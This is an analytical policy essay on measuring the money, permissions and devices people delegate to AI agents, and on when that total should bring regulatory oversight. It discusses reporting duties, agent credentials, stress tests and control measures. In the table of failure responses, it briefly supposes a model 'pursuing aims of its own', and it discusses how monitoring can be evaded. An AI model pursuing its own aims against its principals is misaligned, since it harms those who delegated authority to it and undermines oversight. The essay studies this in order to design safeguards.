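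Estimates of how many clients automatically follow an adviser's recommendations depend on how "automatically" is defined. Iliev and Lowry's *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) found that more than 25% of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Paul Rose's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* (2021) counted 114 institutions that voted in lockstep with one of the two advisers in 2020.

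A fund and its adviser may reach the same view separately, so agreement between them doesn't prove influence. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) measures the influence of ISS, a proxy adviser that examined pay plans more closely at companies whose share returns fell below a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise alike, so differences in their shareholder votes could be traced to ISS's advice. A negative recommendation reduced support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

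A developer could measure its model's influence in a similar way, by randomly changing the order in which the model lists equally good products and seeing how purchases change. The proxy studies were possible because American mutual funds must publish their votes. Nobody publishes a comparable record of the decisions people make on a chatbot's advice.

### What would transfer

The last row of the table applies the same four tests to an AI model family.

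| Device | Common unit? | Legal holder? | Record of each grant? | Single point of control? | Most useful part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | Yes, dollars of listed securities | Yes, the manager | Yes, client agreements | Usually the manager | Threshold and check on double counting |
| Large trader rule | Yes, shares or dollars traded | Yes, the trader | Yes, account records | Yes, the trader | Identifier that connects accounts |
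| CFTC aggregation | Yes, contracts in one commodity | Yes, the controller or owner | Mostly, but not implied agreements | Yes for control, not always for ownership | Adding accounts that follow the same strategy |
| Bank score | Yes, euros turned into shares | Yes, the banking group | Yes, in the bank's books | Yes, the group's management | Measuring damage separately from likelihood |
| Proxy advice | Yes, votes | The client keeps the vote | Partly, in private instructions | The adviser, unless clients override it | Testing whether advice changes decisions |
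| AI model family | Only within each account, such as money | No single one | Scattered among developers and deployers | The developer for copies it hosts, nobody for downloaded ones | Not applicable |

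## Designing a reporting duty

Form 13F works because the law specifies which fund managers must report, what they must count and when. No major AI law seems to do this for the authority people delegate to a model, although the European rules come fairly close.

### What AI laws already collect

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning a risk that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely through the European market. A model can get this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (the threshold in the Act as adopted in 2024) or if the European Commission designates it.

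Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of registered end-users and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only one criterion, so the Commission could still decide not to designate such a model. Commission guidance says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind agents. A list of tools can show that a model is able to operate a checkout page, but not how many people let it do so or how much it may spend.

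The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign as a way to comply with the Act, goes further. It lists access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. They must also monitor the model after release, and the code lists privacy-preserving analysis of logs as one possible method. A developer could include all three accounts in its report, but the code doesn't call for such figures.

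The AI Office could perhaps request this information itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers, according to Yicai. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A new legal criterion based on delegated authority looks further off. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which work on systemic-risk criteria was among the Commission's lower priorities for the year.

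The Act also requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them and keep logs, as Reed and colleagues explain. That could eventually produce good records of what agents do, but Yicai reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

In the United States, three states have laws for developers of "frontier" models, the ones that take the most computation to train. New York's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI, an insurance research firm. Such a threshold measures something closer to capability than authority, so a weaker model could fall outside the law no matter how much authority people delegate to it.

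California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model's capabilities and intended uses. Developers must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires identical plans and public reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois's SB 315 requires reports to include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer might list bookkeeping as an intended use without stating how many bank accounts its customers had connected to the model.

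California, Illinois and New York all require reports of critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These reports could show how much authority an agent had, but only for agents involved in an incident, and only after it had happened.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. Testing a model before release can show its capabilities, but usually nobody outside the developer has delegated anything to it yet.

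| Law or scheme | Closest information | Money | Permissions | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Users, autonomy, tools | No | Types of tool, not grants | No |
| EU code of practice | Uses, oversight, access to tools and physical systems | If the developer volunteers it | If the developer volunteers it | If the developer volunteers it |
| California SB 53 | Intended uses, risk summaries, incidents | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps |
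| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus audits from 2028 | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps | After an incident, perhaps |
| US voluntary framework | Access to unreleased models | No | No | No |

### Who should report

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design for counting a model's users. The study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that whoever makes a model available, through an app or an API, should report each month how many people used it. A regulator would add up the figures for each model. A cloud company would report on the models it hosts for others, and a firm would report on a model it runs for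 its own staff.

Röttger and colleagues prefer these reports to surveys and download counts. But their measure, like a count of customers, leaves out where and how people use the model. They think a model's reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but the danger they consider is biased answers that gradually shift opinions. Their view seems reasonable for a chatbot but doesn't apply to agents that can empty bank accounts.

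Double counting is probably negligible for users but may not be for money, especially where budgets pass through chains of agents. A duty to report delegated authority therefore needs to cover several parties whose figures a regulator can compare.

| Reporter | What it can report | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that runs the product | Grants, caps and approval rules | Whether every payment went through |
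| Host of the model | Which model served each product | Caps that the product enforces |
| Card network or bank | Completed payments, cards shared by several agents | Mailboxes, locks and unused grants |
| Identity provider | Which agents a person has registered | What the agents then did |
| Device maker | Devices linked to an assistant | The model behind the assistant |

The main reporting duty should fall on the firm that runs the product, because people set their limits in the product. That firm is the deployer for a supermarket's assistant and the developer for Muse or Dots. The other parties would supply figures to check its reports against.

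Suppose the supermarket reports that a million customers have set monthly spending caps for its assistant totalling $100 million, and that the assistant spent $6 million in November. The card network's records show $9 million in payments from the same assistant. Either the supermarket has missed a third of the spending or another product is using its identifier. The developer reports that the supermarket stopped sending requests to its model on November 20, but the supermarket's report still names that model. The supermarket has probably switched models without updating the form. A regulator with only the supermarket's report would not find either problem.

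### A one-page report

The regulator could combine the firms' figures into one page for each model family. The top of the page would give the date, the products covered, the number of firms that reported and the share of the money held by the ten largest. The page below uses the invented family from the earlier estimate, with invented sectors and irreversible shares.

| Line | Money | Permissions | Actuators |
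|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars per month | Mailboxes from which agents may send | Door locks that agents may open |
| Standing total | $10.0–13.0 billion | 5.8–6.6 million | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Unattended share | 40–50% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Used in November | $0.53–0.59 billion | 2.3–2.5 million | 300,000–320,000 |
| Irreversible share of that use | 15% | 100% | Unknown |
| Largest sectors | Wholesale 31%, households 17% | Households 71%, law and accounting 8% | Homes 88%, holiday rentals 9% |
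| Known gaps | 500 accounts without caps, products with an unnamed model, downloaded copies | Mail that agents open through a browser, downloaded copies | Two lock makers that did not report |

A real report would need more lines for permissions and actuators, such as calendars and vehicles. The irreversible share is the part of the month's use that nobody can undo. It is 100% for the mailboxes because nobody can reliably recall a sent message. It is unknown for the locks because, although anyone can relock a door, the lock maker doesn't know whether someone has already walked in and stolen something.

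Firms should probably report every month, as Röttger and colleagues suggest for user counts. Quarterly reports with Form 13F's 45-day deadline would have been too slow for Muse, which launched on September 8. A report for September 30 could have arrived as late as November 14, more than two weeks after Meta announced that over 10 million people had set up the agent. A firm should also report within days of changing a default setting if the change greatly increases its unattended total, as Anthropic's switch to auto mode may have done.

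The AI Office is the obvious recipient of these reports in Europe. The United States has no equally obvious one, but New York is a reasonable place to start. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law creates an office with rulemaking power inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That power may not cover delegated authority, but the department already supervises banks and insurers. Regulators in different countries would have to share totals, because a faulty update can reach American and European users on the same day.

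The regulator should publish the page for each family but keep individual firms' reports confidential. It should also withhold some detail on what agents can reach indirectly. For example, it should publish the total number of bank accounts that agents could enter by resetting a password, since that is useful to the public, but not a breakdown by bank, which would help thieves.

### Agent identifiers and signed credentials

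The regulator can match reports only if the supermarket, the card network and the developer use the same name for the same agent. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors have proposed identifiers for particular instances of agents. An identifier could be a simple number or come with documentation of what the agent is and can do. An identifier alone doesn't prove that anyone authorised the agent to act.

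South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a paper that Chan also co-wrote, add that proof. They start from OpenID Connect, a widely used system that lets a person log in to one service with an account from another, and describe a credential made of three digital records, called tokens:

- **The user's ID token** identifies the person. The identity provider, which is the company that checks the person's login, issues and signs it.
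- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems.
- **The delegation token** gives the agent permission to act, within stated limits and until a stated date. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.

In the case of the woman with the grocery budget, the process might work like this:

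1. She logs in to her identity provider and registers her shopping agent there.
2. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent spend $100 a month on groceries and household goods until the end of 2027.
3. The agent presents the tokens to a shop.
4. The shop checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date before it accepts the order.

If somebody changed the $100 to $1,000, her signature would no longer match the token and the shop would reject it. The shop can't tell from the token how much the agent has already spent elsewhere that month, so the card network still has to enforce the cap.

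Credentials like these would make counting easier in two ways. An expiry date would remove forgotten grants from the standing total, because the agent could no longer use them. The limits would also be in a form that a regulator could add up with software, such as "$100 a month" instead of "don't spend too much". South and colleagues recommend machine-readable rules for the resources an agent may use, including files, accounts and websites. A person could describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into rules, and then check the result.

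The agent-ID token is the natural place to record the model family, version and host. A product like Dots, which switches between models, would have to list every model it may use and then record which one it used for each action. A token with a valid signature could still name the wrong model. A regulator could catch this if the company hosting the model signed a short record of each request it handled. The records would need to contain only the time, the product and the model, not the conversation.

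Some of the necessary parts existed by late 2026, besides the stand-in card numbers that ChatGPT's wallet uses. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (September 2025) uses signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025) lets agents sign their requests so that shops can recognise them. Both protocols are meant to make individual purchases trustworthy, not to add up authority by model. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's papers on delegated authority were still drafts that described the problem.

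South and colleagues found in 2025 that the Model Context Protocol handled communication and some access controls, but not broader identity management. Even a complete credential system for shopping would not cover an agent that logs in with a stored password.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A badly designed reporting duty could produce a central list of what millions of people's agents can open, read and spend. Thieves would want that list, and the police might too. The best protection is for each firm to keep its customers' records and send the regulator only totals.

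Some double counting is hard to remove without comparing individual records. A card network could find the cards that several firms' assistants can use and report only the size of the correction. A calendar provider might be able to do the same for calendars connected to two assistants, but nobody else could.

Credentials also create a privacy problem, because in a system like OpenID Connect the identity provider may be able to see which services a person's agent visits. South and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable credentials, which let an agent reveal only the facts a service needs. A shop could learn that the woman had authorised the purchase without learning her name. But if she appears under a different code at every shop, nobody can easily tell that the codes belong to one person. When counting permissions, it may be better to accept some double counting and report a range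 than to track people across services.

Firms will also have commercial reasons to object. If the published total for banks rises from $4.0 billion to $4.9 billion in the month when one bank launches its agents, competitors can make a good guess at the size of the launch. To limit this, the regulator could round the figures, delay them by a few months and merge any sector with fewer than, say, five firms with another. Illinois has accepted a similar limit on its public reports about AI incidents. They may not include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

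The disadvantage is that the most concentrated authority may disappear from the published figures, as it may when Anthropic discards small clusters. The regulator would still see it, but the public would have to trust the regulator to notice. Independent auditors could at least check the underlying figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, of the three states, only Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers. But those audits test compliance with the state's safety law and wouldn't cover a supermarket's spending caps.

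### Splitting, renaming and not looking

Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. If the duty applied to products with at least 10,000 grants, a company with 50,000 could divide its product among six subsidiaries with about 8,300 each. To prevent this, the duty should count grants across all companies under common control. California's law already has a suitable definition of "affiliate", which covers control through intermediaries (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). That definition wouldn't cover independent franchisees that all use the same agent, so the model's host should also report any large group of products with nearly identical instructions and tools.

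A developer could similarly split one model's total by selling the model under several names. The European code of practice partly addresses this by generally treating versions with different fine-tuning or tools as one model when assessing systemic risk. A reporting duty could also have developers declare which earlier model each new one came from, and auditors could check the training records. This works less well when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model. The two models share no weights and have different owners, but the second may have learned some of the first one's mistakes.

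Firms could also lower their customers' caps on the day of the count and restore them the next morning. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the date afterwards, since a register that records every change can reproduce the total for any day in the month.

A firm that wants to avoid reporting a large figure may be most tempted not to measure it. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring can produce the evidence that makes a firm liable, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A reporting duty would make this worse if it let firms leave unknown amounts blank. It would be better to require firms to report the highest plausible value for any unknown amount. A firm that hasn't recorded the caps on 1,000 company cards, each with a $20,000 credit limit, would have to report $20 million until it could show that the true figure was lower. This would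 give firms a reason to find out, though some published totals would be too high at first.

### Small firms

A reporting duty shouldn't force a small business, such as a florist with an ordering agent, to hire a compliance officer. Röttger and colleagues want a threshold that most firms can apply without much analysis. They prefer to base it on users because even a small company can have many users. They expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users and hundreds of providers to report. For delegated authority, a count of users would miss a firm with 40 corporate clients and $1 billion in caps. It would be safer to require a report from any firm that exceeds one of three limits, such as 10,000 grants, $10 million in monthly caps or 1,000 actuators.

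Those limits are guesses, because nobody yet knows how grants are spread among firms. Röttger and colleagues address the same problem with user counts, and sensibly propose to start collecting reports several months before setting the final thresholds.

Sampling can account for most of the authority held by exempt firms. Suppose 300 large firms report $9.0 billion in caps for a model family, and 10,000 small firms are exempt. The regulator picks 500 of the small firms at random and finds that their caps average $160,000. The estimate for all the small firms is 10,000 × $160,000, or $1.6 billion, which brings the total to $10.6 billion. Only one small firm in 20 has to fill in the form, and its agent software supplier could fill in most of it automatically. The sample could still miss a few small firms with very large caps.

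### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't report what others do with them. Röttger and colleagues solve much of this problem by making the host responsible, whether it is a cloud company offering the model to customers or a bank running it on its own servers. Under the same rule, the bank would report its agents' authority under the family of the model it had downloaded, and the original developer would report only on its own products.

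Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they are unlikely to add much to a count of millions of users. That exemption is riskier when measuring authority, because one investor with a downloaded model and a $50 million trading account counts as a single user but has delegated as much money as 500,000 households with $100 caps. The limit on monthly caps should therefore apply to individuals too, although enforcing it would be difficult. The investor's broker could ask whether an agent controls the account, much as brokers already record large traders' identification numbers.

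Hosts abroad may ignore the reporting duty, and criminals certainly will. A card network could still report payments that seem to come from agents without credentials, but nobody would have comparable figures for agents that use mailboxes. Shops and banks could refuse agents without credentials, which would encourage honest users of downloaded models to register but would also encourage everyone else to disguise their agents as people.

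## Deciding whether a high total should bring oversight

A regulator with the one-page report on the invented model family would know that its agents may spend $10.6 billion a month. The regulator could simply keep counting, or it could put the developer under extra oversight. The argument for extra oversight has five premises:

1. The total is large.
2. The grants share a common cause of failure.
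3. The people and firms that make the grants neither see nor bear the joint risk.
4. The existing duties of developers and deployers miss that risk.
5. Extra oversight would do more good than harm.

All five have to hold. Someone could, for example, accept that the copies may fail together and still think banking regulators deal with the problem well enough.

### How much is a lot

For this argument, a total is large if the joint loss would be more than the people who end up paying for it can absorb. A household in the example can lose its $100 and carry on, but a small business that loses $2,000 just before payday may not be able to pay its staff, and a shop may have to refund thousands of orders at once. Nobody seems to have compared the joint loss from a real model with what the people paying for it could absorb.

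Agents' purchases are still small, which is a good reason not to restrict anyone based on shopping data alone. The check against shop sales put these purchases at $0.3 billion to $3.2 billion a month worldwide, and Visa expects agent payments to stay "very small" next to its other business over the coming year. These figures are a weaker reason to do nothing, because they cover only part of agents' authority and agent orders on Forter's network grew 16-fold in three months.

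Oversight also takes a long time to set up. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that a Bank of England committee began monitoring the financial sector's dependence on outside suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few of them could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers in 2023, and the Treasury first used it in July 2026, nine years after the monitoring began. By contrast, Muse reached 10 million users in six weeks. It therefore makes sense to collect the figures now and restrict nothing until they are available.

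### Twenty million off switches

The premise about a common cause has the most support, since an outage stops every copy that depends on the failed service. The main objection is still that the authority comes from many separate grants, and each principal can revoke her own.

Revoking access saves more money the sooner it happens. Suppose a faulty update affects a tenth of the example's unattended money, or $424 million, and the agents would waste it evenly over ten hours. If people notice the problem and withdraw access at a rate that would reach half of them within a day, they save only about 13% of the money, and roughly $370 million is lost. If the developer stops every copy after two hours, the loss is about $85 million.

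These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should care more about how quickly the developer can detect a fault and halt the model than about how easily each user can withdraw authority from it. Downloaded copies are the exception, because users' own withdrawals may be the main protection there.

### Who pays for a joint failure

The woman with the grocery budget sees only her own account, so she can't consider the joint risk when she sets her cap. Nagaraj and Lee argue that connected firms will also spend too little on prevention, even if each behaves sensibly.

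Suppose a break-in at a payroll company can spread to ten of its customers but no further, and each customer's risk rises by 5% of the payroll company's own. Every unit of risk the company removes for itself also removes half a unit across its customers combined. The company considers only its own risk, so in Nagaraj and Lee's model it buys two-thirds of the prevention that would be best for all eleven firms. Meetings and voluntary codes wouldn't close the gap, because the company's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend a compulsory minimum level of prevention that rises with a firm's connections.

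The model leaves out a developer that serves all eleven firms. Such a developer has its own incentive to prevent a joint failure, because it would lose many customers and might face lawsuits. OpenAI's quick reversal of its flattering GPT-4o update suggests that this incentive can work. But a developer that earns $20 a month from a user may lose only that $20 when the user's agent wastes $100, unless a contract or a court makes it pay more. The premise therefore holds for most principals but only partly for developers.

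### What sector regulators already cover

Many of the most dangerous uses of agents are in sectors that already have regulators. A bank can't excuse a failed payment by blaming its software supplier. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains that European financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, and that they must consider their dependence on a model's developer even if they bought the software from someone else. If every bank manages these risks well, a new oversight regime will have less to do.

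Supervising firms one at a time can miss a shared problem. Suppose 200 banks use the same model to pay invoices, and each has tested a plan to switch to the same rival if the model fails. Every plan may pass its own review, but the rival may not have enough computing capacity to take on all 200 banks on the same morning. Someone would have to review the plans together to discover this.

According to Walker (2026), *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) found that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures in finance. This figure doesn't show how many of those failures hit several firms at once, or whether any involved AI.

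Britain and the EU now directly supervise some suppliers to financial firms because rules for individual firms weren't enough. Both regimes apply only to finance, and nothing quite like them covers a household that has connected its email and front-door lock to an AI model. The EU AI Act's reach criterion is based on how many business users a model has, not on what they let it do.

### Britain's critical third parties

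The Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of firms use them. The law sets no threshold in pounds or market share.

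According to HM Treasury, a designation normally takes about six months. Regulators make a recommendation, the supplier usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury then generally decides within another three. It publishes each designation as a regulation, which Parliament does not debate or approve. Regulators can later recommend removing a supplier's designation.

The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on these four for their infrastructure. The figure shows that the group matters, but we can't tell from it how many organisations depend on any one of the four, or what would stop working if that one failed.

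Regulators can gather information from a designated firm, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The firm must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation differs from authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. This regime is therefore better suited to outages than to a model that stays online and makes bad payments.

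On November 17 the Treasury named five more firms: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that oversight applies only to specific systemic services, such as certain technology platforms. In its response to the designation, BlackRock described Aladdin, the investment software it has supplied to other institutions for more than 20 years.

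Britain's oversight of BlackRock is probably the closest precedent for an AI model. The British regime covers the company as a supplier of technology that other firms share, so the Treasury didn't need to settle the American dispute over whether managing clients' assets makes a firm dangerous.

### DORA's registers

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used those registers to choose which suppliers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19 in November 2025. The list includes cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

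The criteria include how important a supplier is to the financial system, what part it plays in essential financial activities, and whether firms could find an alternative. A lead overseer can then request information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

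The registers are the most useful part of DORA for measuring delegated authority because customers file them, so a supplier can't stay off the list by declining to measure its own importance. Adding the underlying model's name, the spending cap and the approval rule to each entry would make the list of contracts something close to a register of grants of authority, though only for financial firms.

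### No developer designated for its models

Neither regime had designated an AI developer for its models by early December 2026. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and are on both lists, but the authorities designated them as cloud providers. Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither list.

That may change in Europe. At a conference in Paris on December 2, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the DORA criteria in future, according to Business Quarter. Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there is no timetable. Some developers may see supervision as a way to reassure banks. This is one reason the FCA's distinction between designation and authorisation matters.

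Nagaraj and Lee think a shared model already fits the usual criteria for designation. These are how important a service is, how easily firms can replace it and how many rely on it, and they apply to any technology. Their view seems right in principle, but at most 9% of the British firms that answered the regulators' survey were using agents for sensitive work such as payments and trading, or planned to within a year. On that evidence, a designation today would rest more on what banks may soon delegate than on what they already have.

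### Choosing a trigger

If regulators want a numerical trigger, they have to decide which number to use. The table applies six invented rules to the invented family.

| Trigger | Example rule | Main weakness | Result for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing total | $5 billion a month | Counts money that agents can't spend alone | Met, at $10.6 billion |
| Unattended total | $5 billion a month | Depends on what counts as approval | Not met, at $4.24 billion |
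| Irreversible use | $500 million a month | Misses authority that agents haven't used | Not met, at about $80 million |
| Share of a sector | 30% of agents' unattended money | Doesn't respond if every family's total grows | Unknown without other families' totals |
| Growth | Standing total doubles in six months | Catches tiny new products and misses stable giants | Unknown from one month's report |
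| Stress test | A simulated faulty update loses over $100 million | Expensive, and depends on the scenario | Depends on how the developer releases updates |

The choice between standing and unattended authority determines whether the family exceeds the $5 billion threshold. The unattended total is better for judging the risk from faulty updates, but it is harder to estimate, and its range of $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion spans the threshold. If firms must report the highest plausible value for anything they haven't measured, the family's unattended total would probably exceed $5 billion until its deployers found their missing caps. Even at $4.24 billion, the total would pass the threshold in two months if it grew 10% a month.

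Basing the trigger on unattended authority also gives developers a reason to add approval screens that offer little protection. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. A developer could move a billion dollars from "unattended" to "approved" by adding a button that nearly everyone clicks, and the copies would be almost as dangerous as before. The standing total is harder to manipulate this way, which is a reason to use it to decide which developers to examine, even if not to decide what they must do.

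Any trigger based on size may penalise success. People presumably delegate more to a model that makes fewer mistakes, so the safest developer could be the first to reach the threshold. If oversight raises its prices, some customers may move to a less reliable rival just below the threshold. The usual reply is that size, like the bank score, measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is. That justifies scrutinising a large developer closely, but it doesn't justify making it bear the same costs as a careless one.

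A stress test could tell them apart. The developer would introduce a fault into recreated customer setups, and the regulator would measure how much fake money the agents waste before someone stops them. In the example, a fault that affects a tenth of the unattended money could lose up to $424 million if the developer updates every account at once, but only $4.24 million if it catches the fault after updating 1% of them. With a limit of $100 million, the same model would fail with the first release and pass with the second.

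Nagaraj and Lee give another reason to prefer imposed scenarios to past incidents. In their model, the criminals behind most recorded incidents tend to avoid attacks that would disrupt the whole system, while attackers who want such a disruption leave no record until they succeed. A record without system-wide disruptions would then be little reassurance that none will happen. This argument depends on how they model attackers' motives, but such a record is also little reassurance about rare accidents.

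Testing every product would be expensive, so it would be reasonable to use the standing total to choose which developers take the test, and the test result to decide which of them should have extra duties. A small developer with a dangerous product could still go untested unless growth or a serious incident also triggered the test.

### Matching the response to the failure

Designation accomplishes little unless it leads to duties that fit the way the copies might fail.

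| Failure | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Continuity plans with a tested substitute | Many firms may choose the same substitute |
| Faulty update | Staged release, with a quick way back | Some faults take weeks to appear |
| Risky change to default settings | Advance notice to deployers and the regulator | Urgent security fixes can't wait |
| Attack that works on every copy | Default daily caps that banks or card networks enforce | Little help for mailboxes |
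| Misuse by whoever controls the model | Limits that the controller can't change | Outsiders may not control the resource |
| Model pursuing aims of its own | Outside caps and less dependence on one family | Other families may share the tendency |

Staged updates probably bring the most benefit for the effort, since a competent developer may already do something similar. But the first stage has to last long enough to include the relevant tasks. For example, a fault in how agents pay rent might not appear until the first of the month.

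Anthropic's switch to auto mode may have raised unattended authority in many accounts at once. Advance notice of such a change would let deployers check their own limits first. A notice rule would need exceptions for security fixes and for reversing bad updates, because a two-week notice period would have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o in service for two extra weeks.

Daily default caps are more effective than monthly ones. If each of the example's 18 million consumers has a $100 monthly cap, a fault that lasts three days could cost them up to $1.8 billion. Adding a default limit of $10 a day would reduce that to $540 million without changing the monthly total, so a regulator that looked only at monthly totals would miss the improvement. Businesses would need different defaults, because a company that pays one $50,000 invoice a month can't spread it over 30 days. Businesses also account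 for 83% of the overall total, so halving every consumer's monthly cap would cut it by only 8%.

Limits on shared dependence are the most intrusive response. A regulator could forbid any one model family from handling more than, say, 40% of a sector's unattended payments. Nagaraj and Lee also suggest a charge that rises with concentration, modelled on the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. They argue that each new customer slightly raises everyone else's risk by making a shared model a more attractive target, and that the charge would make customers take this into account.

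Spreading a sector across several model families would make outages and faulty updates less damaging. It would help less with mistakes that models from different developers share, and it could push some firms towards a worse model. Using two models also doesn't help much if both rely on the same stored password. Nagaraj and Lee similarly want each group in a divided fleet to have its own credentials.

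### Hard limits and human approval

The case for structural limits rests on Nagaraj and Lee's claim that monitoring can't protect people from irreversible harm caused by a shared fault. They add that monitoring may divert attackers to unmonitored routes. Suppose an attacker divides its effort evenly between two routes, and monitoring then halves the return on one of them. Under their formula, with moderately diminishing returns, the attacker now puts 80% of its effort into the unmonitored route. Total harm falls by about a fifth, but harm through the unmonitored route rises by about a quarter. If the irreversible actions are on that route, better monitoring could make the worst outcomes more likely.

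Anthropic seems to take nearly the opposite view in its February 2026 study of agents. It argues that it's too early to require particular forms of human involvement, such as approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent.

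Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule, but the 97% approval rate supports its doubts about constant prompts. Its evidence about how people supervise agents is less convincing outside programming. Anthropic notes that people can test and review software before releasing it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. The study also predates Muse and Dots, whose users are probably less likely to watch an agent at work.

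Anthropic found another safeguard in the model's requests for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when one agent is confused, but a faulty update could make every copy stop asking at once, so a regulator shouldn't count it as protection against many copies failing together.

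The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Nagaraj and Lee recommend preventive controls such as a hard limit on trades, a revoked password and a payment permission that the agent never receives, none of which requires a person to click a button. A $10 daily limit enforced by the card network would satisfy their demand for prevention without creating the friction that Anthropic objects to. Anthropic's preference for monitoring is reasonable for ordinary reversible work, such as editing code. But intervening after an irreversible action is too late, so a limit outside the model is a better choice for such actions than an approval prompt or an alarm.

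They still differ on timing. Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on a single model before a failure occurs, while Anthropic wants to learn more before prescribing forms of supervision. Nobody has measured how often a shared fault would hit real fleets. There is therefore too little evidence to justify a fixed limit on a model's share of a sector, but enough to justify measures that are easy to adopt and reverse, such as daily caps.

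### When the overseer becomes too powerful

Oversight could also create a new concentration of power. A government that knows which model runs the most agents knows which developer to pressure, even if it receives only totals. If it can also force the developer to withdraw the model, it can stop all those agents at once. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June showed that this can happen.

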